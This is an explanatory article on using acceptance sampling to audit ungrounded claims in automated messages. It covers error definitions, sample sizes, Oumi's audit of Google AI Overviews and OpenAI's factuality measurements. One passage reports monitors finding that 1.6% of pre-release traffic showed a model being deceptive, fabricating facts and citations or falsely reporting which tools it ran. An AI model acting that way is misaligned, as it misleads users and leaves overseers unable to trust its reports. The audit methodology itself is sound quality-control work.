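# Acceptance sampling and audit design for detecting ungrounded claims in high-volume automated outputs

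## Why high-volume messages are checked by sample

Acceptance sampling is a method of statistical quality control in which an inspector draws a random sample from a large set of items, counts the faulty ones and accepts or rejects the whole set on that count. Engineers developed it for telephone parts and armies adopted it for ammunition, but the same arithmetic applies to text. Large language models now write more letters, case updates and search summaries than any staff could read, and some of these texts contain statements that their source material doesn't support. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported on a study of AI Overviews in which about one claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources.

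### Grounded is not the same as true

A claim is one statement of fact in a message that a reader can check separately. "Your form arrived on 3 March and your first payment is due in May" contains two claims. A claim is ungrounded if the sources the system received or cites do not support it, even if it is true.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a source supports a claim by putting "According to" and the source in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. For example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month his album *Wonderwall Music* was released (November 1968) supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, even though the paragraph doesn't state his age. So support can include inference, but not guesswork.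 Under the rubric in *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), a paper on what AI agents should retain about their users, a conclusion about a person is acceptable if several independent signals point to it, but not if it rests on a single weak signal or is merely plausible.

A true claim can still be ungrounded. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models a data sheet about a neighbourhood and labelled each claim in their answers separately for source and correctness. An invented example in the paper describes a spot in central Paris as among the liveliest corners of the Marais. This is correct for the coordinates, but the name "Marais" is not in the data sheet. The example also mentions "over 90 restaurants", though the sheet lists 79, and three metro stations, though the sheet has no transport data. All three claims are ungrounded by the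 definition above, and only the first is true.

A grounded claim can also be false. Early in 2026, a BBC technology journalist named Germain published a page on his own website falsely claiming that he was great at eating hot dogs. According to Futurism, ChatGPT and two Google products were repeating the story less than a day later, while Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as true. An answer that repeated and cited the page was grounded but false. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Citation-Alignment Fallacy" for treating accurate citations as proof that a report is correct, since the cited page may itself be wrong or out of date.

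Judging answers by faithfulness to a reference rather than by factual correctness can greatly change the error count. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a human annotator label 900 model-written answers for factual correctness, then had other models label the same answers. The annotator passed 147 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B as correct. GPT-5.4, one of the judge models, flagged 144 of those 147 when it was told to assess faithfulness to a short reference answer, and 40 when it was told to assess factual correctness. Much of the gap came from correct answers that added true details missing from the reference.

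For messages about a person's own case, grounding is usually the better standard. A reviewer can check it against the file, whereas checking truth may mean telephoning the person or a third office. Checking grounding also catches a model that fills a gap in the file with a correct guess, which matters because its next guess could be wrong. Valjakka and colleagues, whose target was truth, accept that faithfulness is often the right target when a system works from supplied evidence. However, an audit of grounding will not catch a mistake in the file itself. If a clerk typed the wrong date of birth, a message that repeats it will pass.

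### What volume changes

A hypothetical service sends 1,000,000 messages a month about people's individual cases, such as whether an application has arrived, which document is missing, or when a payment is due. A language model writes each message from the person's file. An error is a message with at least one ungrounded claim of the severity the audit counts.

If a reviewer needs two minutes (also an invented figure) to compare a message with its file, checking every message takes about 33,000 hours a month, the full-time work of roughly 200 people. Few organisations that automate the writing would pay for that many reviewers.

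Now suppose the error rate is 0.1%, or one message in a thousand. An office that sent 100 messages a month would make a mistake about once in ten months, and could apologise for each one. The invented service makes about 1,000 mistakes a month, or 33 a day. Yet a manager who reads 100 of its messages will find no mistakes about nine times in ten. A clean result is therefore likely whether the service misinforms a thousand people a month or nobody. Telling these cases apart takes a sample of known size, drawn in a known way, and some arithmetic.

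### Where the method came from

Manufacturers faced this problem first. Harold Dodge, at the telephone equipment maker Western Electric, wondered how many pieces of a delivery an inspector had to examine. He and Harry Romig worked on the answer at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Their group developed two central ideas. By 1924 they had the idea of capping the probability of accepting a batch whose fault rate has reached a stated tolerance, and by 1927 the idea of capping the average fault rate that remains after inspection. Dodge and Romig (1929) set out the theory in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, aiming to protect the buyer at the least inspection expense.

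Industry was slow to adopt statistical quality control. By 1937, only "a dozen or more" mass-production industries routinely used it, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*. The Second World War sped up adoption. Armies need sampling because test-firing every bullet would leave none to ship, while testing none would risk failures in battle, as NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains. Dodge and Romig completed sampling tables for US Army Ordnance in 1942, and intensive courses taught officers and suppliers to use them. After the war, the tables developed into the military standard MIL-STD-105, whose civilian successors are still in use. According to NIST, sampling is called for when testing destroys the item, full inspection costs too much, or full inspection takes too long. Reading a message doesn't destroy it, but reading every message in a high-volume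 system costs too much and takes too long.

### Random samples and the binomial distribution

Everything that follows depends on drawing the sample at random, so that each message in the batch has the same chance of selection. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) describes how to do this by hand for physical goods, by numbering similar chips to match the pieces, mixing them thoroughly in a bowl and drawing as many as the sample needs. A random-number generator does the same for messages. The first hundred messages of a Monday morning, or the hundred that drew complaints, are not a random sample, and errors may be more or less common among them than in the rest of the batch.

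With a random sample, probability theory gives the chance of finding each possible number of errors. For example, in a random sample of three messages from a system with a 10% error rate, each message has a 0.1 probability of being an error and a 0.9 probability of being sound.

- No errors: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.
- One error: it can be the first, second or third message, and each arrangement has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, which makes 0.243 in all.
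- Two errors: again three arrangements, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, so 0.027.
- Three errors: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The four probabilities add up to 1. They form a binomial distribution, and the general rule has the same two ingredients, the number of arrangements and the probability of each. For a sample of n messages and an error rate p,

P(k errors) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

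where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n messages are the errors. For k = 0 the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n. That is where the manager's nine times in ten came from: 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times is 0.905. The same calculation for other error rates gives the following.

| Error rate | Errors a month in the invented service | Chance that 100 random messages contain none |
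|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 36.6% |
| 3% | 30,000 | 4.8% |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the batch. In a batch of 10,000 messages with 10 errors, the chance that 100 random messages are all clean is 90.4%, against 90.5% in a batch of a million with the same error rate. The binomial formula is exact only when each drawn message goes back into the batch before the next draw, but the difference is negligible while the sample is a small part of the batch.

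### Confidence

A reviewer who finds no errors in 100 messages cannot conclude that the other 999,900 have none, but can rule out error rates that would make such a result very unlikely. At an error rate of 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no errors less than one time in twenty, as the last row of the table shows. One in twenty is the customary threshold, so the reviewer can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%. This is still weak evidence of accuracy, because a rate just under 3% would mean almost 30,000 errors a month for the invented service.

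The 95% means that if auditors applied this method every month, the true error rate would be below their stated bound at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular month's rate is below 3%, which would also depend on prior knowledge about the service that the calculation does not use.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the managers of the invented service read 100 random messages each month, accept the month's batch if none is an error, and reject it otherwise. They want to reject almost every batch with an error rate of 1% (the limit rate) and accept almost every batch at 0.1% (the target rate). As the table shows, their rule accepts a batch at the limit rate 36.6% of the time, a probability Dodge and Romig called the consumer's risk. When that happens, 10,000 people get a message with an unsupported claim. The rule rejects a batch at the target rate 9.5% of the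 time, which is the producer's risk, and staff then halt or rework a service that was performing as intended.

With the sample size fixed, the managers can reduce one risk only by increasing the other. If they allow one error in the hundred, they reject fewer good batches but accept more bad ones. Reducing both risks takes a larger sample, as in one case that Dodge and Romig worked out in 1941. The batches held 1,000 pieces, the limit was 3% defective, the consumer's risk was 10%, and ordinary production ran at 0.45% defective. A sample of 75 pieces with no defects allowed met the requirement, but 28.7% of ordinary batches failed (0.9955 to the power 75 is 0.713, the share that passed). A sample of 170 pieces with two defects allowed gave the same protection against bad batches, and only 4.2% of ordinary ones failed. Because inspectors had to examine every remaining piece of a failed batch,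 the larger sample also reduced the average number of pieces examined per batch from 340 to 205.

### Estimating a rate and deciding about a batch

Acceptance sampling uses the number of errors in a sample to decide what to do next with a batch. Dodge and Romig remarked that they did not use the number of defects to "estimate" the batch's quality. In their plan with a sample of 170 pieces, the inspector takes the same action after finding no defects or two, although the estimated defect rates would be 0% and about 1.2%. A third defect raises the estimate only to about 1.8%, but it reverses the decision.

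An organisation needs an estimate with a margin of uncertainty if it wants to publish its error rate or learn whether a new model does better than the old one, but to decide whether to release or hold this month's messages, it needs a rule with known risks. The rule often requires fewer messages, because it only has to distinguish between two error rates that are some way apart. A long run of accepted batches is evidence that the error rate is seldom near the limit, but any single acceptance leaves the actual rate quite uncertain. A manager who reports "we passed" as "our error rate is 0.1%" is therefore claiming more than the sample supports.

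### The order of decisions

An audit consists of five decisions, and the order matters because each depends on the ones before it.

1. Define the error. The auditors write down which claims count, how serious they must be and which sources can support them. The 144 flags that fell to 40 under a different instruction are a warning of how much hangs on this.
2. Set the limit. The tolerable rate should come from the harm that an error does, and the auditors should fix it, along with the two risks, before anyone sees a result. A team that finds two errors and then picks a limit that two errors satisfy no longer has the risks it states.
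3. Draw the sample, at random and from the whole batch. Dodge and Romig advised against mixing products made under different conditions in one batch, so a month in which the service switched to a new model is better treated as two.
4. Judge each sampled message against its file. The 1941 theory assumes an inspector who never overlooks a defect. Human reviewers do overlook them, and so do automated ones, and every miss makes the batch look better than it is.
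5. Decide, by the rule from step 2. In the telephone factory a rejected batch went back for full inspection, and workers corrected or replaced each defective piece. The invented service can do something similar with messages that it has not yet sent. For those already delivered, rejection means finding the people who received a wrong one and writing to them again.

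## What counts as an error and which messages are sampled

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. Auditors define both and choose which messages to sample from. These choices can change the measured rate for the same system by a factor of ten or more.

### Claims, messages and cases

Suppose every message contains 10 claims, and each claim has a 1% chance of being ungrounded. If the claims are independent, a message has a 0.99^10 = 90.4% chance of containing no ungrounded claims. The other 9.6% of messages contain at least one and count as errors. A manager can therefore truthfully report an error rate of 1% per claim while almost one recipient in ten reads something unsupported. To keep errors to 0.1% of such messages, only about one claim in 10,000 could be ungrounded.

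Ungrounded claims in a message often share a cause. For example, a model that receives the wrong person's file will get the name, date and amount wrong together. Suppose 1,000 messages contain ten claims each, and 100 of the 10,000 claims are ungrounded. If the errors are independent, they fall in about 96 messages. If they come in groups of five, they fall in 20 messages, and if they fill whole messages, only 10. A claim error rate of 1% can therefore mean that anywhere from 1% to 10% of messages contain an error, so an auditor who needs the message rate has to count messages with errors.

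The length of messages also affects how often they contain an error. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks, describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. If the first figure means 23% fewer errors per claim, about a quarter more claims per response would explain the gap (0.77 × 1.26 = 0.97).

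Some systems examine many cases and send a message only when they find something. For these systems, the gap between the error rate per case and the error rate per message can be much wider. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines language models that screen each day's news reports for an event that happens on one day in a thousand. He assumes a 1% error rate both for missing a real event and for inventing one.

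- The event happened and the models flag it: 0.1% × 99% = 0.099% of days.
- Nothing happened and the models flag it anyway: 99.9% × 1% = 0.999% of days.

Ten alerts in eleven are false. The 1% is an optimistic assumption, because Kucharski took it from a leaderboard for summarising short documents, which is easier than spotting rare events.

The invented service could run into the same problem. Suppose it screens 1,000,000 files a month for a missed deadline, 1,000 people have actually missed it, and the service writes to everyone it flags. With Kucharski's error rate, it sends a correct warning to 990 people and a false one to 9,990. Its error rate is 1% per case screened but 91% per message sent, and the second figure describes what recipients get. An auditor who samples the messages will notice this within minutes, but will never find the 10 people who missed the deadline and received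 no message. Finding them requires a separate sample of cases, including those that produced no message.

### Oumi's audit of Google's AI Overviews

The choice of unit strongly affected the results of a well-publicised audit. At the request of the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results. It took its queries from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi analysed 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3, according to the Times article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*.

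An automated browser ran each search, expanded the overview and took a screenshot, which a second program turned into text. The pipeline then downloaded the cited web pages and extracted the passages the citations pointed to. GPT-5 judged whether the overview answered the question correctly. HallOumi++, a model built by Oumi, judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence. Oumi checked a small sample of both models' judgments by hand.

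For the February round, Oumi reported that about 91% of overviews contained the correct answer, that the cited passages supported 67% of claims, and that 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Someone could praise or condemn the product by choosing among these figures, without misreporting any of them. By Oumi's own definition of a trustworthy overview, 61% were untrustworthy, but Oumi's headline gives the figure as 50%.

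"Correct" applied only to the answer to the query. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. The 91% rated correct can therefore include overviews with false statements. Unsupported claims also seem to cluster within overviews. If 67% of claims are supported and the claims are independent, an overview with five claims would be fully supported 13.5% of the time. At least 39% of overviews were fully supported, so either most contained only two or three claims or the unsupported claims were concentrated in fewer overviews.

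The Miami Herald reported that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two rounds, but the share of correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported by their links therefore fell from about 54% to about 40%.

A Google spokesperson disputed the study, saying that SimpleQA contains errors and that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds a reason to expect a high failure rate: SimpleQA's makers kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and designed them for models without internet access.

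Oumi replied that Google prefers its own fact-checked set, which contains about a quarter of the same questions, and that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. This is a fair answer to the complaint about wrong reference answers, but not to the complaint that the questions differ from ordinary searches, because a corrected subset of hard trivia questions is no closer to what people usually type into Google. The scores also measure correctness, so they can't show whether citations would support the answers better on everyday searches.

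This matters most for the figure that was repeated most widely, tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The Times got it by applying the error rate to Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year. The multiplication is right (9% of about 570 million searches an hour is roughly 51 million), but the figure depends on two assumptions the audit did not test: that every search produces an overview, and that overviews are wrong as often for everyday searches as for SimpleQA questions.

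Oumi also couldn't see what text Google's model had received. It assumed that the model received the cited passages with their page titles and URLs, but acknowledged that the model might have used other parts of those pages or sources the overview did not list. Some "unsupported" claims may therefore rest on text the model did have. That hardly matters to a reader checking an answer, but it does matter to an engineer measuring how often the model generates claims without a source. Oumi also analysed only overviews whose citations all pointed to passages it could locate, and those may differ from the rest.

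Finally, Oumi sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and its write-up of the audit offers readers free credits. It used a version of the judge that it had not released, so outsiders could not rerun the audit exactly. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and a company looking for a scandal would have had little reason to invent the rise in accuracy. But the 67% is best read as one interested party's estimate for difficult questions.

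### Live traffic and test prompts

An organisation that audits its own messages can avoid most of these problems, because it has the file the model received and can sample the messages it actually sent. Test prompts remain useful before a launch, when there is no traffic yet, and for comparing two models on the same questions. But an auditor cannot use the error rate on test prompts to estimate how many recipients were misinformed without knowing how those prompts relate to the real cases.

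The sample should consist of messages as people received them. If the auditors rerun the model on a real case, they may be judging a different text. The Miami Herald noted that Google's system can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. The auditors should also make the random selection after each message is final. If the operators know in advance which messages will be audited, they can route those to a better model or have someone check them, and the sample will then make the rest of the batch look better than it is.

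A random sample from the log covers only logged messages. Suppose the invented service sends 1,000,000 messages but logs only 970,000, and 0.1% of the logged ones are errors. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.097%, if none of the missing messages are errors, to about 3.1%, if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing messages may well be unusual, for example ones that the system sent again after a crash. The auditors should compare the log with an independent count, such as the delivery company's invoice, before sampling.

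Leaving out a language or a channel has a similar effect. Suppose 5% of the service's messages are in languages that no reviewer reads, and 1% of these are errors, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The audit reports an error rate of 0.1%, but the true rate is 0.145%, and 500 of the month's 1,450 errors are in messages the audit could not sample. If the organisation can't find reviewers for those languages, it should say that its figure excludes them. It should also say so if automated phone calls are excluded because reviewers only see text.

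### How OpenAI has measured factual errors

OpenAI has published several estimates of errors in conditions close to real use. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for factual errors in the responses. This measures truth rather than grounding, but the sampling problems are the same. The card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the following results.

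| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o when measured per claim, but slightly worse when measured per response. gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, with an error rate of 4.5% per claim. If those errors were independent, 29% of responses would contain at least one. The published figure of 4.8% is far lower, probably mainly because it counts only major errors. Clustering of errors within responses may also contribute, but the chart doesn't separate the two effects.

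The choice of prompts also mattered. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers three public sets of test prompts, on which gpt-5-thinking got at most 1.0% of claims wrong. That is less than a quarter of its rate on production-like prompts, although OpenAI used a different grading procedure, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. Test prompts can therefore bias the measured error rate in either direction. SimpleQA probably overstates it for a search product, while these sets may have understated it for a chatbot.

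OpenAI kept the two units for GPT-5.2. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that with browsing, the model got fewer than 1% of claims wrong in each of five fields, including law, finance and news. The company also ran automated monitors over large samples of live traffic from a pre-release trial and classed 1.6% of it as deceptive. That category includes fabricated facts and citations and false reports about which tools the model had run, but excludes honest mistakes.

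OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a way to estimate rates of disallowed content and deception before a launch. OpenAI took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply and labelled the result automatically. It warned that traffic changes over time and that it could not always rebuild the original context. When it repeated the exercise for GPT-5.5, the estimated rate of fabricated facts went up, and OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details had produced false positives. The invented service should expect false positives if it strips names and dates from the files before reviewers see them, because a grounded date will then have no visible source.

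OpenAI's later factuality tests concentrate on hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated August, reports results on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in facts, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of two models in the release, cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses only flagged conversations and reports how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI warns in both documents that these rates do not describe ordinary use. Hard cases are efficient for comparing two models because they produce many errors to count, but the August 2025 test is more informative than the 2026 tests about how often ChatGPT misinforms people today.

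### A written rule for labelling

Reviewers need a rule that settles the common doubtful cases before they meet them. For the invented service, it might read as follows.

1. Compare the message with the file as it stood when the model wrote the message. Use no other knowledge of the person.
2. List the claims.
3. For each claim, note the passage that supports it. Inference is allowed if it passes the "According to" test.
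4. Label the claim ungrounded if there is no such passage, if the file contradicts the claim, or if two passages conflict and the message presents one version as settled.
5. If the claim is that something is missing, search the whole file.
6. Accept general facts, such as office hours, only from a written list.
7. If in doubt, write "unsure" and pass the message to a second reviewer.
8. Count a message with several ungrounded claims as one error, and leave out claims below the severity that the audit counts.

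Several of these points address problems found in the Google audit. One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, and linked to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1987 and the correct year, 1986. Without point 4, one reviewer might pass that claim and another fail it. Another overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organisation's own site, which listed him. A service that tells people "we have no record of your form" can make the same mistake, and a reviewer who only glances at the first page of the file won't catch it.

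Point 6 concerns claims that are neither clearly supported nor clearly unsupported. According to Oumi, HallOumi++ labels claims as "supported" or "unsupported" but also uses labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge". Finer labels help engineers find out what goes wrong, but to count errors, auditors must decide in advance which labels count as errors. They must also decide how to count messages that reviewers mark "unsure". If reviewers find 2 errors and 8 unsure messages among 1,000, the error rate is 1.0% if the unsure messages count as errors and about 0.2% if they count as correct or are dropped without disclosure.

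### When reviewers disagree

Two careful reviewers applying the same rule will still label some messages differently. To find out how often, the auditors have both reviewers label the same messages without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure is the share of messages on which they agree, but it is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose each reviewer flags 10 messages in 1,000, and only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 990 messages, or 99%, but each flagged only half of the messages the other did.

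Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, two people who each flagged 1% of messages at random would agree on 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 98.02% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49, even though the raw agreement is 99%.

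For GPT-5, OpenAI had people assess claims that its automated grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often each called a claim correct. If both did so half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.5. If both did so 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82%, so 75% would be worse than chance. OpenAI also inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. So human labels can't simply be treated as the truth, though the evidence for this would be stronger if the inspectors had not known which label came from whom.

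If two reviewers label the same 200 random messages from a service with a 0.1% error rate, they will probably see no errors, so auditors can't use their agreement to judge whether they would label errors the same way. A better test is a practice set in which perhaps half the messages contain ungrounded claims, including many borderline ones. The auditors can have the reviewers label this set before the real sample and rewrite any part of the rule that the reviewers interpret differently.

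When two reviewers disagree about a message in the real sample, a third can decide, seeing the message and the file but not who gave which label. Auditors can also do without a third reviewer and count a message as an error if either reviewer flags it, or only if both do. In the example above, the first rule gives 15 errors and the second gives 5, a threefold difference in the reported rate, so the auditors should choose between them before seeing any labels. If there is a third reviewer, that person should write down the reason for each decision. If a decision changes the definition of an error, the reviewers must apply the new version to the messages they have already labelled, or the sample will mix two definitions.

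## Setting a tolerable error rate for each kind of harm

Once reviewers can label errors consistently, the managers have to decide how many errors are too many. Statistics can't settle this, because it depends on how much harm an error does and who suffers it. But the managers can make their judgment easy to inspect by stating how many errors of each kind they would tolerate in a month and dividing by the number of messages:

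limit rate = tolerated errors per period / messages per period

### Three classes of harm

Manufacturers usually sort defects by their consequences. A critical defect makes a product dangerous or illegal, a major one makes it likely to fail or hard to sell, and a minor one is a flaw in workmanship that doesn't affect its use. Companies define these categories differently, so a buyer and a seller have to agree on the definitions before inspection starts.

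The invented service could use the same three classes.

- **Critical:** the claim could cost someone their income, home or legal rights, or accuses them of wrongdoing. An example is telling a person who can still appeal that the deadline has passed. The managers tolerate 10 of these a month, so the limit rate is 1 in 100,000.
- **Major:** the claim costs someone money or time, such as a wrong payment date or a request for a document that the office already has. The managers tolerate 1,000 a month, or 0.1%.
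- **Minor:** the claim has no support but little effect, such as saying that a form arrived on Tuesday when the file shows Wednesday. The managers tolerate 10,000 a month, or 1%.

A message with several ungrounded claims goes into the class of the worst one.

The managers should be able to explain how they chose 10, 1,000 and 10,000. They could base the numbers on how many errors the staff can correct. Suppose a caseworker needs two days to undo the effects of a critical error and half an hour for a major one. Ten critical errors would then occupy one person for a month, and 1,000 major errors for about three. But staff can only correct the errors they hear about. If recipients report one critical error in five, eight people a month are left with the consequences, and the managers may decide that 10 is too many.

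The managers in the earlier example, who read 100 messages a month, used 0.1% as their target rate. That is now the limit for major errors, so the target for those errors has to be lower. Checking the limit for minor errors requires reading about 300 error-free messages, but checking the limit for critical errors requires about 300,000, which is too many for people to read.

According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the customer should decide the defect rate that makes a batch bad enough to reject. This makes sense in manufacturing, where the customer has to use the parts and can buy them elsewhere. Someone who depends on a public office for benefits can't go elsewhere and seldom has any say in that rate. If the office alone sets it, the supplier is also acting as the customer, so it would be better to involve people who represent the recipients.

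### The risk to one recipient

A per-message error rate that looks small to a manager can look large to someone who gets many messages. If each person receives 50 messages a year and 0.1% of messages contain a major error, the chance that all 50 are free of major errors is 0.999^50 = 95.1%, so each person has a 4.9% chance of receiving at least one. The service's 12 million messages a year would go to 240,000 people, and nearly 12,000 of them would receive at least one major error.

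| Class | Tolerated errors a month | Limit rate | Chance of at least one in 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | 0.001% | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| Major | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Minor | 10,000 | 1% | 39.5% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent and that everyone's messages are equally likely to be wrong. The managers can also set the limit based on the risk to each recipient. If they want at most one person in 100 to get a major error in a year, the limit has to be about 0.02% per message, or 200 errors a month instead of 1,000.

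### Comparing the cost of checks and errors

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming described a way to decide on cost alone in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his "all-or-none rule". Let k1 be the cost of checking one item, k2 the cost of missing a faulty one, and p the share of items that are faulty. Checking an item costs k1, and leaving it unchecked costs p × k2 on average. (Replacing a faulty item costs the same either way, so it cancels out.) The two are equal when

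p = k1 / k2

Checking every output is cheapest if the error rate is above this break-even point, and checking none is cheapest if it is below. Checking only some is not the cheapest option in either case, because each extra check saves or loses the same amount on average.

In one of Deming's examples, a company tested every integrated circuit it put into its televisions. A test cost $0.30, repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, and 0.015% of circuits were bad. The break-even point was 1%, so testing lost the company almost $0.30 on each circuit, or $17.76 on each 60-circuit television. In another example, checking a department store transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even point was 0.05% and the error rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

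For the invented service, suppose a check costs $2 and a missed error costs $500, so checking breaks even at an error rate of 2 / 500 = 0.4%. Checking all 1,000,000 messages costs $2 million a month. At an error rate of 0.1%, missed errors would cost $500,000, so the service saves money by checking nothing. At 1%, they would cost $5 million, so it should check everything.

The same formula can be used to calculate the cost of an error from its limit. If the managers treat the three limits as break-even points, they are assuming that a critical error costs $200,000, a major one $2,000 and a minor one $200. The last figure seems too high for a wrong weekday, so on cost alone they could relax the minor limit. This calculation considers each class separately, but one reading of a message can find errors of all three classes. To decide whether to read every message, the managers should therefore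 add up the expected costs. If the errors instead cost $50,000, $500 and $5, a service exactly at its three limits would lose $0.50 + $0.50 + $0.05 = $1.05 per message, which is still less than the $2 cost of a check.

Deming's rule assumes a single kind of part, a supply of replacements, and a final test that every product with a bad part fails and every other product passes. A television factory has such a test, so it discovers each bad circuit it missed and pays for the repair. The service has no such test. A recipient who misses a deadline because of a wrong date may never learn why, and the loss doesn't appear in the service's accounts. If the managers count only their own costs, perhaps $50 for handling a complaint, the break-even rate rises to 4%, and under the rule they would check nothing while up to 40,000 people a month receive an error. They therefore have to include the recipients'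 losses in k2, even though those losses are hard to price.

The rule also assumes a stable error rate. Suppose the rate is 0.1% in nine months out of ten and 1.1% in the tenth, after a faulty update. The average is 0.2%, below break-even, so under the rule nothing would be checked. But in the bad month the errors cost $5.5 million, and checking everything would have cost $2 million. A modest monthly sample can reveal the bad month, so sampling is worthwhile when the error rate is unstable. SPC for Excel points out that even for a stable process, "no inspection" means inspecting just enough to know that the process is still stable.

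### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, combines a cost comparison with a fixed limit. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes three kinds of criterion that regulators use and a weakness in each. An equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the cost, but can lead to rules based on unrealistic worst cases. A utility criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, but puts no upper bound on risk. A technology criterion requires the best available controls, which could mean requiring a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicines plant.

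HSE's framework uses all three and divides risks into three regions.

- **Unacceptable:** HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.
- **Tolerable:** people accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that those responsible have assessed it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically.
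- **Broadly acceptable:** the risk is about as small as those people ignore in daily life, and HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions.

HSE published figures for the boundaries, but only for the risk of death.

| Boundary | Who bears the risk | Risk of death per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | Workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above | Members of the public, when the risk is imposed "in the wider interest of society" | 1 in 10,000 |
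| Broadly acceptable below | Both | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE has a separate criterion for disasters at a major industrial site. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE calls the figures guidelines, to be read with common sense. It similarly explained in its earlier document on nuclear power that it did not apply precisely the same limits to every industry, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise the use of such targets in practice. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidance for inspectors on what is reasonably practicable, but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

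The managers of the invented service can use HSE's method, though not its limits, which are for deaths. HSE's figures are risks per person per year, so the managers would first decide the maximum yearly risk for any recipient. Suppose they choose 1 in 1,000 for a critical error. At the limit of 1 in 100,000 messages, someone who receives 50 messages a year has a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is tolerable. Someone with a complicated case who receives 200 messages a year has a risk of 1 in 500, twice the maximum, so the managers have to halve the limit to 1 in 200,000.

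They would also choose a much lower rate at which they stop looking for improvements. Between that rate and the maximum, they would compare the cost of each improvement with the harm it would prevent, as in Deming's rule. Most decisions would therefore depend on cost, but saving money could not justify exposing anyone to more than the maximum risk.

### Rates that large platforms publish

Social media companies publish sampled error rates for a different kind of failure, harmful content that gets past their controls. YouTube's "violative view rate" estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, the company has reviewers check a sample of viewed videos, then calculates the rate with a 95% confidence interval.

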